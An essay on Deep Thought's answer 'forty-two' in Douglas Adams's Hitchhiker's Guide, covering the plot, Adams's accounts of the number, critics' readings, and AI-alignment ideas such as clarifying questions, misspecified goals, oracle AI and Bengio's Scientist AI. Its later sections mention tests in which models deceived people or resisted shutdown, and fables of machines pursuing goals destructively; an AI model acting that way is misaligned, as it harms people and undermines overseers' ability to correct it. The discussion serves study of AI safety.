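# Deep Thought and 42: Douglas Adams's story of an answer without a question

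## What happens in the story, and what Adams said about it

Deep Thought is a fictional supercomputer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a comic science-fiction story by the English writer Douglas Adams (1952–2001). Aliens build it to find the answer to "Life, the Universe and Everything". After computing for seven and a half million years, it answers "forty-two", and the aliens discover that they cannot say what the question was. Writers on artificial intelligence cite the episode when discussing vague requests, badly stated goals and machines that only answer questions.

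Adams first wrote the story for radio. BBC Radio 4 broadcast the first series of six episodes in 1978, and the computer gave its answer in the fourth, on 29 March, according to the web essay *Douglas Adams’ 42* (2026). The scene appears to be Adams's own work, since SF Encyclopedia's *Adams, Douglas* lists a co-writer, the producer John Lloyd, only for the fifth and sixth episodes. Pan Books published the novel in October 1979. The wording varies a little between versions. This Day in Quotes' *The answer to everything…Life, the Universe, and Everything…is…* (2017) has the machine announce "the answer to everything", while the novel, quoted below, has the answer to "the Great Question".

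Six terms help in discussing the episode. An *ill-posed question* leaves open what would count as an answer, even in the asker's own mind. An *underspecified query* is a request from someone who has something definite in mind but leaves out information needed to identify it, such as a request for train times to Newcastle that doesn't mention which Newcastle. A *misspecified objective* is a goal people give a machine that differs from what they want. An *oracle AI* is a proposed AI system that only answers questions. A *clarifying question* is one the machine asks the user before it answers. *Abstention* means declining to answer because the question does not support an answer.

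### The request and the answer

The aliens, whom Adams calls hyperintelligent pan-dimensional beings, build Deep Thought to settle the meaning of life for good. They are tired of the constant bickering about it, which keeps interrupting their favourite game. The computer is the size of a small city. Before anyone has connected its data banks, it has reasoned from "I think therefore I am" to the existence of rice pudding and income tax.

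On the day Deep Thought is switched on, two programmers, Lunkwill and Fook, sit down at the console to give it its task. It first tells them that it is only the second greatest computer in the universe and that it will one day design a greater one. Fook then asks it to tell them "the Answer". Deep Thought asks, "The answer to what?" Fook says "Life!", Lunkwill says "The Universe!", and they finish together with "Everything!" They have named a very large topic without asking anything about it, so their reply gives no way to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

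Deep Thought calls the task "tricky" but says it can do it. Fook asks whether there really is an answer, and Lunkwill asks whether there is a simple one. Deep Thought replies "Yes", which could answer either question. It then confirms that an answer exists, without repeating the word "simple", and adds that it will have to think.

Retellings tend to omit this exchange. Ten years after Adams's death, the Mail & Guardian described a computer that ponders life, the universe and everything for 7.5 million years and then solemnly announces a number. In the novel, the computer asks its makers a clarifying question within moments of hearing the request. They answer it badly, and it takes the job without asking again. An abridged reprint of the chapters, Adams's *The Answer to Life, The Universe, and Everything* (subtitled "A Parable"), keeps the clarifying question but cuts the interruption that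 follows.

Two philosophers, Majikthise and Vroomfondel, interrupt on behalf of their trade union and demand that the programmers turn the machine off. LitCharts' study guide *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to the Galaxy* quotes their complaint at length. Majikthise argues that the search for ultimate truth belongs by law to working thinkers, and that a machine that found it would put them out of work. Vroomfondel wants "rigidly defined areas of doubt and uncertainty", but neither philosopher asks what the question is.

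Deep Thought replies that its circuits are already "irrevocably committed" to the calculation and that the program will take seven and a half million years. It adds that the philosophers can live very well in the meantime by disagreeing in the press about what the answer will be, and they leave delighted. In this speech, Deep Thought is the first in the scene to use the phrase "the Ultimate Question". The programmers had asked only for an Answer, but their descendants later repeat the phrase as if someone had once known what the question was.

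When the day comes, a crowd fills the square outside. A speaker promises them that they will never again wake up wondering who they are, what their purpose is, or whether it matters, cosmically speaking, if they stay home from work. These are actual questions, but no number could answer any of them. He also promises that the answer will be "plain and simple". Lunkwill had asked hopefully about such an answer, and 75,000 generations later the public expects one.

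Two men named Loonquawl and Phouchg, chosen at birth for this moment, ask Deep Thought whether it has an answer. It says it has, but warns them twice that they are not going to like the answer. They insist on hearing it, and the computer says "Forty-two" with what Adams calls "infinite majesty and calm".

Loonquawl asks if that is all Deep Thought has to show for its work. Deep Thought replies that it "checked it very thoroughly" and that the number "quite definitely is the answer". It suggests the problem is that "you've never actually known what the question is". Loonquawl protests that it was the Ultimate Question of Life, the Universe and Everything, and Deep Thought asks what that question actually is. LitCharts notes that Loonquawl and Phouchg cannot give a satisfactory answer. Phouchg can only say that it is just everything.

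Deep Thought never says that the question was meaningless, though readers often remember this diagnosis that way. It says that its makers did not know the question, and that once they do they will "know what the answer means". By its own account, a question exists, forty-two is the correct answer to it, and someone could in principle find out what it is. Loonquawl and Phouchg cannot verify the answer without the question, so they have to take Deep Thought's thorough check on trust.

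### The search for the question

Loonquawl then asks whether Deep Thought can tell them the question. The machine again says "Tricky", thinks for longer than it did the first time, and says no. But it can design the greater computer it spoke of on its first day. The new computer, to be called the Earth, will have living things as part of its workings and run its program for ten million years. The makers will take on new bodies and go down into it.

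The bodies turn out to be those of laboratory mice, which have been experimenting on humans while appearing to be the subjects. They were originally gerbils, but Penguin (2021) reports that the radio producer, Geoffrey Perkins, changed the species because a former girlfriend of Adams kept gerbils. Five minutes before the program is due to finish, alien bureaucrats called Vogons demolish the planet to make way for a hyperspace bypass. The second novel, *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), explains the demolition differently. A group of psychiatrists hired the Vogons because they feared for their careers if the Ultimate Question came out. The philosophers had tried to stop the first computer for much the same reason.

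Two of the mice, Benji and Frankie, survive but are sick of the project, which Frankie admits they have kept going mostly out of habit. They have an offer of a chat show and a lecture tour in their own dimension, for which they need a question to go with the answer. They first try to buy the brain of Arthur Dent, the story's human hero, because they think ten million years of computing may have left the question encoded in it. Arthur escapes, so they decide to invent one. "What's yellow and dangerous?" does not fit the answer. "What do you get if you multiply six by seven?" does, but Frankie rejects it as too literal and too factual to hold an audience. They settle on a line from a Bob Dylan song, "How many roads must a man walk down?", which pleases Benji because it sounds significant "without actually tying you down to meaning anything at all".

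In the second novel, Arthur tries to find the question himself. Stranded on prehistoric Earth, he draws letters at random from a Scrabble bag, hoping that whatever remains of the program in his mind will guide his hand. The letters spell "What do you get if you multiply six by nine?", but the product is fifty-four, not forty-two. In the novel, the Earth computed the wrong question because the Golgafrinchans, another species whose ship had brought Arthur there, corrupted the calculation by settling on the planet.

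In the third novel, *Life, the Universe and Everything* (1982), Prak, who knows everything that is true, confirms that forty-two is the answer. He also says that nobody can ever know both the question and the answer in the same universe. If anyone did, the two would cancel each other out and take the universe with them, and something even more bizarre would replace it, which he says may already have happened.

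Prak's claim is hard to reconcile with the original scene, in which Deep Thought tells its makers that they will understand the answer once they know the question. There is little point in trying, because SF Encyclopedia considers it difficult to give any one version of the plot priority over the others, and Adams was open about working without a plan. In *Douglas Adams*, a 1979 interview with the journalist Ian Shircore that went largely unpublished until 2007, he said that the radio show "generates the material" and that he then sat down to write a book and make sense of it. The idea of a universe that vanishes once somebody understands it dates from a special episode on Christmas Eve 1978, nine months after the broadcast of forty-two, and Prak connects it to the number only in 1982. An interpretation of the 1978 scene that depends on Prak therefore relies on a later book.

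### Why forty-two

Readers started looking for a code almost at once. In binary, forty-two is 101010, a regular pattern. Readers also found that six times nine equals "42" in base 13, where the first digit counts thirteens, so "42" means four thirteens plus two, or fifty-four. Adams called this a coincidence and said, "I don't write jokes in base 13."

Adams's fullest denial that the number had a hidden meaning is a post of 3 November 1993 to the newsgroup alt.fan.douglas-adams, which *Douglas Adams' 42* reproduces. He wrote that it was a joke and that the answer had to be "an ordinary, smallish number". He called explanations based on binary, base thirteen and Tibetan monks "complete nonsense". He had sat at his desk, stared into the garden, thought "42 will do" and typed it. The next year he published a picture puzzle of forty-two coloured balls in six rows of seven, which encoded the number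 in ten ways and left the reader to work out the questions. He said that he thought he would make a real puzzle because everybody was looking for hidden ones in his work, and that nobody paid it any attention.

Adams gave different accounts of the number's origin on other occasions. In a 1998 interview with Iain Johnstone, which the BBC recorded but never broadcast, he traced it to the comedian John Cleese. He had once worked for Cleese on training films, and Cleese had needed a funny number for a punchline. On the radio programme *Book Club* in January 2000, Adams said the idea had come to him on the way to work one morning. He had wanted something that made no sense whatsoever, and a mundane number would do.

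*Douglas Adams’ 42* cites uses of the number from before 1978, drawn from a 2023 collection of Adams's papers that Kevin Jon Davies edited. In July 1973, during work on a Cleese training film, there was a discussion about the plainest and most boring number for a line about something fitting under a work surface, and forty-two inches went into the script. In a 1974 sketch by the trio Adams-Smith-Adams, Will Adams (no relation) crossed out 79 and wrote 42 over it. By January 1977 the number was part of a comic address on another radio show, "42 Logical Positivism Avenue". The essay therefore doubts Adams's story of the desk and the garden.

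The doubt is fair. Adams told Shircore in 1979, barely a year after the broadcast, that he remembered "very little" about writing the first series and that it was almost as if someone else had written it. He had not gone back to the scene to refresh his memory either. He said he had only ever listened to the second and third episodes, and that all the others worried him for one reason or another. A precise recollection from fifteen years later therefore deserves some caution. But the older material undermines only the claim that he picked the number on the spot. It supports the more important claim, because forty-two's appeal in 1973 was that it was dull.

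The most persistent alternative theory is that Adams took 42 from Lewis Carroll. *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* has a Rule Forty-two, which orders everyone more than a mile high to leave the court, and Adams called his radio episodes "fits", Carroll's word for the chapters of *The Hunting of the Snark*. Carroll may well have influenced Adams, but borrowing the number would not mean that Adams gave it a hidden meaning. Adams's friend Stephen Fry has claimed that Adams told him the true reason for the choice. Fry says it is "completely obvious" but that he will take it to his grave, so there is no explanation to examine.

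As far as anyone has been able to show, the number has no hidden meaning. Every line of Deep Thought's exchange with Loonquawl would still work if the answer were thirty-seven, because the scene depends on a question that the makers never supplied. When Adams wrote "End of story" in 1993, he was explaining how he chose the number, not why he had the computer ask "The answer to what?"

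## How philosophers, critics and AI companies have read the story

Readers disagree about why Deep Thought's makers had no good reply when it asked them what question 42 answered. Some think there was no sensible question, or none that anyone could put into words. The entrepreneur Elon Musk thinks there was one and that finding it is the hard part. Others think Adams was mocking the hope that a computer could settle such a matter. Musk's view is the closest to what Deep Thought tells its makers, though critics have often accused him of misreading the book.

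### A question that makes no sense, or that nobody can say

Julia Galef, who writes about reasoning, treats the scene as a case of dissolving a question, which means showing that it rests on a confusion and leaves nothing to answer. In *The answer to life, the universe and everything* (2017), she credits the method to the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. He argued that many classic problems of philosophy defeat people because they are incoherent, not because they are profound. Galef thinks that "What is the meaning of life?" is one of them. In her view it makes a category error, because life is not the kind of thing that has a meaning or an answer. (Asking how much Tuesday weighs would be a plainer example.)

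She then gives four reasons why people still feel that there must be an answer: they know that everyone will die, they want a purpose from outside themselves, the universe is so large that their lives seem not to matter, and events often happen for no good reason.

Galef uses other parts of Adams's plot to argue against these worries. Arthur's friend Ford Prefect tells some prehistoric people that nothing they do matters, because their planet has only two million years left. Wowbagger, an immortal alien, is miserable because his life will never end. Galef argues that anyone who thinks life would be meaningless in both cases has an incoherent idea of meaning. Arthur does learn what the Earth was for, but this leaves him bewildered rather than enlightened. On the size of the universe, she cites a study in which people cared more about saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 than in a camp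 of 250,000. She suspects that people who measure their lives against the whole universe are making a similar comparison.

Galef gets an important detail of the scene wrong when she writes that Deep Thought blames its baffling answer on a question that made no sense. In the novel, it says only that its makers never knew the question. Her argument about the meaning of life doesn't depend on this detail, and the scene contains better evidence for her argument. The speech to the crowd in the square raises two of her four worries, about purpose and cosmic importance. The makers have combined them in a single grand phrase, and nobody in the story tries to separate them. Galef also concedes that it is not always easy to work out which question would clear up a confusion, which brings her close to agreeing with Musk.

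Mathias Brochhausen, in *Don't Panic! It's the Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (2006), also starts from Wittgenstein but reaches a different conclusion. Wittgenstein wrote in proposition 6.5 of his first book, the *Tractatus* (1921), that if an answer can't be put into words, neither can the question, and that any question that can be framed can also be answered. Brochhausen argues that Deep Thought's makers never framed their question and only paraphrased it. They then gave it to a machine that works by formal logic, and they got what formal logic can supply, a number that was clear in itself but no use to them.

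Galef thinks that nothing remains once the confusion has gone, but Brochhausen disagrees, because Wittgenstein allowed for ethical, aesthetic and religious truths that people cannot state but that show themselves in how people live. Wittgenstein also wrote, in proposition 6.521, that the solution to the problem of life lies in the vanishing of the problem. Brochhausen compares this to the makers building the Earth to find the question, which turns the search into ordinary life on a planet.

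Brochhausen describes the request accurately, since "Life, the Universe and Everything" only names a topic. But Proposition 6.5 fits the rest of the story badly, because it concerns answers that nobody can state, and Deep Thought states its answer easily. The makers lack the question, and Adams's characters all assume that someone could state it. The psychiatrists fear that it will come out, and even Arthur's wrong version from the Scrabble bag is an ordinary arithmetic question.

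Prak's claim that nobody can know both the question and the answer comes nearer to Brochhausen's view, but Prak is talking about what people can know, not what they can say. Brochhausen also reads the choice of a number as a hint at Wittgenstein and formal logic, but Adams's own account of how he chose it counts against this.

### Musk and the search for the right question

Musk read the novel at twelve or thirteen and has drawn much the same lesson from it ever since. He says that the question is often harder than the answer, which is easy once you have phrased the question properly. Gal Beckerman quotes him saying this in an essay for The Atlantic, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 published in translation as *《大西洋月刊》：马斯克、蒂尔 、阿尔特曼如何误读了科幻小说* (2026). New Humanist's *Elon Musk claims to be inspired by The Hitchhiker's Guide* (2025) gives an example from engineering, where someone who asks how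 to improve a part before asking whether the machine needs it may waste the effort.

Musk also gave his biographer, Walter Isaacson, a grander version. He said the book had taught him that humanity must extend the scope of consciousness to be "better able to ask the questions about the answer, which is the universe", as the historian Jill Lepore reports in *How Elon Musk Went from Superhero to Supervillain* (2023). According to VoiceTube's transcript of a November 2023 conversation, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the novel was "a book on philosophy disguised as a book on humor", and added that the consciousness to be expanded could be digital as well as biological.

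Musk was still making the point in late 2025, when he told the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath that the questions "we don't even know to ask" are probably the most important, according to a transcript by The Singju Post. The VC Corner, an investors' newsletter, paraphrases him as linking this to forty-two in the same interview.

Musk's company xAI used the idea to describe its chatbot. *Announcing Grok* (2023) introduced Grok as "modeled after the Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy" and intended to answer almost anything and, "far harder", to suggest what questions to ask. The Guide is the electronic travel handbook that gives the series its name. xAI mentions neither Deep Thought nor forty-two, but the claim that suggesting questions is harder than answering them is Musk's.

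All the test results that xAI published with the announcement measured how well Grok-1, the model behind the chatbot, could answer questions that other people had written and knew how to mark. It scored 63.2% on a set of programming tasks, 73% on a multiple-choice test covering many subjects and 59% on a Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics. xAI published no measure of how well Grok could suggest what questions to ask, which the company had called far harder. One item in its research plans came a little closer to this, since xAI wanted its models to seek human feedback when necessary.

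Musk's view of the scene has good support in the novel. Deep Thought explicitly tells its makers that their problem is not knowing the question. It also finds the question harder than the answer, since it computed the answer itself but had to design a greater computer to look for the question. Galef contradicts this part of the plot, and Brochhausen has to explain it away.

The rest of what Musk says fits the story less well. In the story, the answer comes first, after an enormous calculation, and Deep Thought's makers need the question only to understand it. Musk instead has the question phrased first and the answer following easily. He also adds the idea that the answer is the universe, which Adams doesn't say.

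The story also gives little support to Musk's hope that more consciousness will lead to better questions. The makers try something very similar when they build a planet that uses living things as part of its workings. The program fails, and the mice settle for a line that sounds deep. Ronan Farrow compared Musk with these mice in his New Yorker profile *Elon Musk's Shadow Rule* (2023). He wrote that the mice began out of simple curiosity, but started to think about talk shows after the search made them famous. Farrow granted that Musk's projects have real substance, but he thought Musk also "wants to be on the show".

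### Satire of the rich and of the all-knowing computer

Lepore has been Musk's most persistent critic on this subject. She called the *Guide* an indictment of luxury capitalism in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2022). In her 2023 essay, she rejects the lesson that Musk gave Isaacson and describes the story as, "among other things", a satire of imperialism.

Lepore quotes passages about the great days of the former galactic empire, when life was largely tax free and nobody was poor, or at least "no one worth speaking of". Its merchants grew so rich that no planet satisfied them, perhaps because the sea was the wrong shade of pink, so an industry arose to build them custom-made ones. She adds that Adams's typewriter had a sticker reading "End Apartheid", a pointed detail because Musk grew up in South Africa under apartheid.

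Lepore returned to the argument in her 2026 book, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, a history of what she calls the rule of humans by machines that corporations make. Jennifer Szalai's review, *Rule by automation* (2026), quotes her description of the novel as "an eviscerating indictment of imperialism, the uber-rich and unregulated capitalism". Lepore complains more broadly that technology leaders take science fiction as "a set of assembly instructions", a phrase from the book quoted in Better Living Through Beowulf's *Tech Bros Stuck in Sci-Fi Childhood*.

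Lepore's evidence shows that Musk leaves out a great deal, but not that he is wrong about Deep Thought. The passages she quotes describe Magrathea, the planet whose people built luxury worlds and later built the Earth to order. Adams could make fun of rich people who buy planets and, in the same novel, joke about a question nobody asked.

Beckerman criticises Musk's reading of the scene more directly, asking whether he failed to notice how absurd it is to wait millions of years for a computer to explain its makers to themselves. The objection is reasonable, but Beckerman mistakenly says that the Magratheans built Deep Thought, when in the novel they built the Earth.

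The Finnish writer Tommi Melender (2026), in *Luku 42 muutti Elon Muskin elämän*, makes the clearest case that Adams was laughing at faith in computers. He argues that Adams used forty-two to ridicule the idea that an all-powerful computer could find the purpose of existence, not to offer a real answer. Melender credits Lepore with the point about the very rich, but this argument is his own. Lepore came close to it in Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of 'the artificial state'* (2026), where she said that powerful people in technology had missed the book's warning and taken it as a fantasy in which machines replace people in "deciding how we live our lives".

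New Humanist lists asking the right question among the lessons Musk has learned, but faults him for missing the lesson that machines do not have the ultimate answer. It suggests that people find that answer by living their lives, not by asking anyone, human or AI.

Melender is explaining why the scene is funny, and he has a strong case. Adams raises enormous expectations of the computer and then has it produce a deliberately dull number. But Melender's reading is hard to defend if one takes the plot literally, because Deep Thought insists that forty-two is the answer and Prak later confirms it.

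Even so, the makers look more foolish in the scene than Deep Thought, which at least sees what went wrong. One can accept Melender's account of the joke and still think that Musk has correctly described the makers' mistake. Szalai doubts that the dispute matters much in practice. She writes that Musk may not care what the novel means, and asks whether better close reading would really save anyone.

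### Who cites the story about AI

While Galef and Brochhausen wrote about the meaning of life, others have used Deep Thought to discuss the AI systems that people now consult every day. Anand Vardhan marked Adams's birthday on 11 March 2026 with *What a Douglas Adams classic can teach us*, an essay for the Indian news site Newslaundry. He argues that AI can produce answers quickly and convincingly, but that their quality depends heavily on the questions, and that people remain responsible for deciding which problems are worth solving. He applies this to India, which has built large digital systems for identity and payments and is now exploring AI in farming, health care, education and translation. He argues that technical sophistication is no substitute for being clear about what such systems are for.

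xAI began from much the same moral and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Vardhan wants people to take more care over their questions, while xAI wants a machine to help supply them. The makers in the story try xAI's approach when they order a second machine, and they still don't get a question.

Vardhan makes two mistakes in retelling the story. He says that philosophers commissioned Deep Thought, but they tried to have it switched off. His second mistake, which affects his argument, is to write that the machine did exactly as instructed and that the real problem was a badly framed question. Deep Thought's clarifying question shows that it knew something was missing, and it took the job anyway. Someone who draws lessons for AI from the whole scene might therefore expect more of the machine as well as of its users.

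In his short story *The Big Question*, the physicist Tom Murphy imagines a machine that does more. Two AI developers, both keen fans of Adams, call each other Lunkwill and Fook. They work at the Institute for the Future of Artificial Intelligence Learning, whose initials spell "I FAIL", and their computer is called Actual Thought. They ask it to design a skyscraper for Chicago. Twenty minutes later it delivers the drawings and supply lists, along with permit applications that nobody requested. It then designs a passenger jet without being given a list of requirements, because it already has information about luggage, airports and tired pilots.

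The developers next ask how humans rank among other forms of life and what makes them so special. Actual Thought replies, "Your question makes little sense." It says it can tell that they want flattery, and explains why no ranking exists by asking how they would rank a kidney against a pancreas. It finds the part about being special more sensible, and answers that every species is special in what it does for the others.

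Murphy's machine handles defective requests in two ways. The order for a skyscraper is underspecified, so the computer fills in the missing details from what it knows. The request for a ranking is ill-posed, so the computer declines to rank anything and explains why.

His developers are slower to see the difference. Before they ask the Big Question in front of a worldwide audience, they recall that their namesakes "were not specific in framing the question", and they resolve to choose their words carefully. That would help someone who already had a definite question in mind, but Adams's Lunkwill and Fook had only a topic.

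Even Lepore uses a different story from Adams's to discuss how AI might go wrong. In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction* (2026), when asked what technology leaders get wrong about the genre, she cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that destroys humanity to make more paper clips. Following the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, she argued that this single-minded machine resembles a modern corporation. Bostrom's example is also more familiar than Adams's in technical writing on AI alignment.

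## Which failure the story shows: arguments about questions, objectives and oracles

Bostrom's paperclip maximiser has a definite goal and does harm by achieving it. Deep Thought's makers get into difficulty earlier, because they cannot say what they want the machine to find out. Logicians who study questions can describe that difficulty fairly exactly.

### What a question has to fix

In 1973 the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed that the meaning of a question is the set of its possible answers. "Which city is the capital of Australia?" stands for a set of statements that includes "Canberra is the capital" and "Sydney is the capital". People understand the question if they know what belongs in the set, even if they don't know which statement is true. Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel gave a fuller account in *The Logic of Questions and Answers* (1976), in which a question presents a range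 of alternatives and indicates how many of the true ones the asker wants. Someone who asks for an example of a prime number below ten wants one, while someone who asks which numbers below ten are prime wants all four.

Checking a reply therefore means establishing first whether it is a possible answer to the question, and then whether it is true. "Purple" is not a possible answer to the question about Australia, while "Sydney" is possible but false. "Forty-two" cannot be checked even for the first step, because "the answer to everything" does not specify a set of possible answers.

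A number becomes a statement only when it answers a question, so without a question nobody can confirm or refute it. Forty-two is true as a reply to "What is six times seven?" but false as a reply to the question that Arthur drew from the Scrabble bag.

The makers never take "everything" literally. They hope for something simple, and when Loonquawl complains about the number, he doesn't say that it is incomplete. Taken literally, the word could fix a set, and the request would then be for a complete description of the world. Forty-two would be wrong on that reading because it leaves out nearly all of the world.

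Deep Thought insists that a question exists, but the makers' request would still be ill-posed. Forty-two could be the true answer to a question that nobody has stated. Someone who finds "42" in the margin of a lost exam paper likewise learns nothing from it, though it may well be the right answer to question nine.

Some questions about the meaning of life are better defined than theirs. In the nineteenth century Richard Whately noticed that "Why?" can ask for a reason, a cause or a purpose. "Why are we here?" has an answer in biology if the asker wants a cause, but that answer will disappoint someone who wants a purpose. If the asker has one of these in mind, the question is underspecified, and a listener can ask which one they mean.

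### When asking back is worth it

A simple case shows how to calculate the value of asking. A driver in England asks, "How long is the drive to Newcastle?" This could mean Newcastle upon Tyne, in the north-east, or Newcastle-under-Lyme, in the Midlands. Suppose a machine gives the first reading a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4. A right answer scores 10, a wrong one scores 0, and asking which town the driver means subtracts 1 for the time and annoyance.

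If the machine guesses the likelier town, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it asks first, the value is 10 minus a penalty of 1 for asking, or 9. Asking is better as long as the penalty is less than 4.

In general, if *p* is the probability of the likeliest reading and *V* is the value of a right answer, asking is worthwhile when the loss from asking is less than (1 − *p*) × *V*. With *V* at 10, the limit falls to 0.5 when *p* is 0.95, so a machine that still asked at a loss of 1 would be wasting the driver's time. The limit rises when wrong answers do damage. If a wrong answer counts as −5 and *p* is 0.6, guessing yields only 4 on average, and asking is worthwhile up to a loss of 6. The machine could also give both driving times, which is often the best reply when there are two towns, though listing every time would be impractical with two hundred.

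These sums assume that the driver's reply will settle the matter. If it does so only with probability *r*, and the machine otherwise guesses as before, asking yields 10*r* + 6(1 − *r*) − 1, or 5 + 4*r*. This is better than guessing only if *r* is above one quarter.

When Deep Thought asks "The answer to what?", *r* is zero. Lunkwill and Fook have no particular reading in mind, so they can't report one, and the machine has no readings to assign probabilities to. A clarifying question can help such people only by making them notice this and revise what they are asking. That would have been worth another try before a calculation of seven and a half million years. Nobody can calculate how much it would have been worth, however, because nobody can put a value on a right answer before knowing what would count as one.

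### Midas, paper clips and a simple answer

Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) retells the legend of King Midas, after whom the computer scientist Stuart Russell named the problem of badly stated goals. Midas values wealth, measures it in gold and wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold. He forgets that he also wants to eat and to hug the people he loves, and in this version he dies alone. Bostrom's machine turns the whole universe, including people, into paper clips. In a third fable, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a machine ordered to make people happy measures happiness by counting smiles and fills the universe with tiny smiley faces.

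In all three fables, anyone can tell whether the wish has come true, because gold, paper clips and smiles can be counted. The harm is to things that people value but did not think to mention. Heylighen argues that nobody could mention them all. Even a shopper who judged a product by 24 criteria, such as price, safety and elegance, could not score it precisely on each or say exactly how much each should count.

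The comparison with Deep Thought holds up to a point. Its makers want the bickering about the meaning of life to stop, but they order an answer. Simplicity is the only feature of the answer they ask about, and forty-two is simple. They never ask that the answer make sense to them or have any bearing on their lives. They get something they could ask for instead of what they wanted, like the pupils' test scores in Heylighen's everyday example, which teachers raise instead of helping the pupils to understand.

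*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a goal as misspecified when it has several interpretations and an AI may pursue it in a way that people did not intend. This definition seems to bring the story closer still to misspecification, because "Life, the Universe and Everything" allows many interpretations. But Deep Thought's makers did not intend any one of them, so it had no intended meaning to miss.

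The comparison also fails on the effect of more computing power. Bengio and colleagues warn that a powerful machine can amplify a small ambiguity in its instructions into serious harm. More power would make a paperclip maximiser more dangerous, but it would have made Deep Thought say "forty-two" sooner and left its makers equally puzzled. The possible repairs also differ, because Midas could have improved his wish by making an exception for food, even if Heylighen is right that he would never have finished the list, while Deep Thought's makers cannot add exceptions until they have a question.

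Heylighen doubts that anything like the paperclip maximiser will exist. He argues that language models take their goals from users' prompts and absorb human values from the text they learn from, so they have no drive of their own to survive or dominate. Bengio's group reads the evidence differently, citing tests in which models have deceived people or resisted shutdown. Whoever is right about the danger, the paperclip maximiser has a definite goal that leaves too much out. Deep Thought's makers also leave things out, but their main failure is asking an ill-posed question.

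### Machines that only answer questions

Deep Thought also resembles an oracle AI, which some researchers have proposed as a safer kind of machine. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits Bostrom with the name. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* (2014) says that even a pocket calculator is a very narrow oracle by the definition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

Bostrom's case for oracles rests partly on comparing them with what he calls genies, which carry out a command and then wait for the next one. A genie seems more dangerous because it has to act in the world. If people would only feel safe with the genie locked away, they might do better to ask an oracle for blueprints and do the building themselves. Bostrom also thinks an oracle could be useful even if its goals differed from its owners'. His reservations are that someone could misuse an oracle that worked exactly as intended,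 and that anyone able to build a good one could probably build a more general AI too. According to *Superintelligence 15*, he does not find it obvious which type is safest. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) had already concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

Yudkowsky (2008) had attacked the idea some years earlier in *Dreams of Friendliness*. People who propose an oracle usually suppose that it would need no goals because it would just answer questions. Yudkowsky replies that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. It has to choose what to find out, which methods to use and which of countless possible replies to give. He compares this with a person who glances at a watch and says "7:30". Answering feels effortless, but it depends on wanting to answer, on a brain shaped by evolution and on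 a watch that somebody had to buy. An oracle powerful enough to be worth consulting would search very hard for something, and Yudkowsky thinks such a search is dangerous if the machine doesn't share its users' values. For example, a crude version might fill the universe with tiny users who ask easy questions.

Without claiming that an oracle is impossible, he argues that people would have to give it the goal of answering questions "the way the programmers meant them", and that this phrase hides most of the problem. The phrase is even less help with Deep Thought, because its programmers meant nothing definite.

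Yudkowsky also asks why an oracle that knew which questions people should ask would need people to ask them. Such an oracle would have to know what matters to people, and building an oracle was supposed to avoid the problem of giving a machine that knowledge. This is a problem for Musk's hope that a machine will supply the questions. Deep Thought is not such a machine, since it cannot find the question.

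### Scientist AI

Bengio's group proposes Scientist AI, a system meant to keep an oracle's usefulness while removing the goals that worry Yudkowsky. In the 2025 design, one part forms theories that explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. The system learns to explain what people do rather than to imitate or please them. The group expects it to help scientists, check the actions of other AI systems and assist research on building smarter ones safely.

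*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) updates the design and sets out a central part of it mathematically. It describes a Predictor that deals only with statements that are either true or false. A user gives it a statement *y* and some context *x*, and it estimates the probability that *y* is true given *x*. The design tries to stop the machine from developing preferences in the first place, whereas earlier work on oracles tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed. Training compares the Predictor with a fixed body of data and never rewards it for what happens after someone uses its answers. Any planning takes place in separate software that people can inspect.

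This partly answers Yudkowsky. The training still involves a very powerful search, but the search is for accurate probabilities and not for effects on the world. The remaining danger is that training might produce a harmful Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability of this:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

The researchers sort the possible Predictors, before any training, into groups with similar scores on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply the dangerous share of any group. For example, if *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability would be at most one in ten thousand. The safety argument depends on both *R* and *C* being small. The researchers expect *R* to be small because serious harm would take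 many coordinated false answers, and *C* to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world. They give no measurements to support either expectation.

The Predictor could not accept Lunkwill and Fook's request. "Life, the Universe and Everything" is neither true nor false, so somebody would first have to turn it into statements that are one or the other. The design records a sentence that makes no factual claim as the fact that someone said it. It would store "Red is the best colour" this way, and it could store Deep Thought's announcement as the fact that a computer said "forty-two". That would avoid treating the number as established knowledge, but people still wouldn't know what the question was.

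The system can also withhold an answer, mainly when a safety check finds that releasing it would carry too high a risk of harm. This differs from declining to answer an ill-posed question, which the Predictor would never receive. People or other software must still put a vague worry into a usable form. The 2026 design specifies what the software that converts ordinary text into suitable statements must achieve, but gives no finished method.

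Scientist AI is still in development. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build it. LawZero (2026) announced in July 2026 that the chip-maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing its core components. In September the Canadian and German governments committed 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate the first working products in 2027, which will first be used to block harmful actions by other AI systems.

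### True answers, and answers that people act on

One can infer from Adams's story that a true answer can be useless. Arbital's *Oracle* gives another example, a machine that could safely report whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. Its users would understand its answers, but nobody knows how to use them to save the world. Deep Thought's answer, by contrast, is useless because its makers don't know what question it answers.

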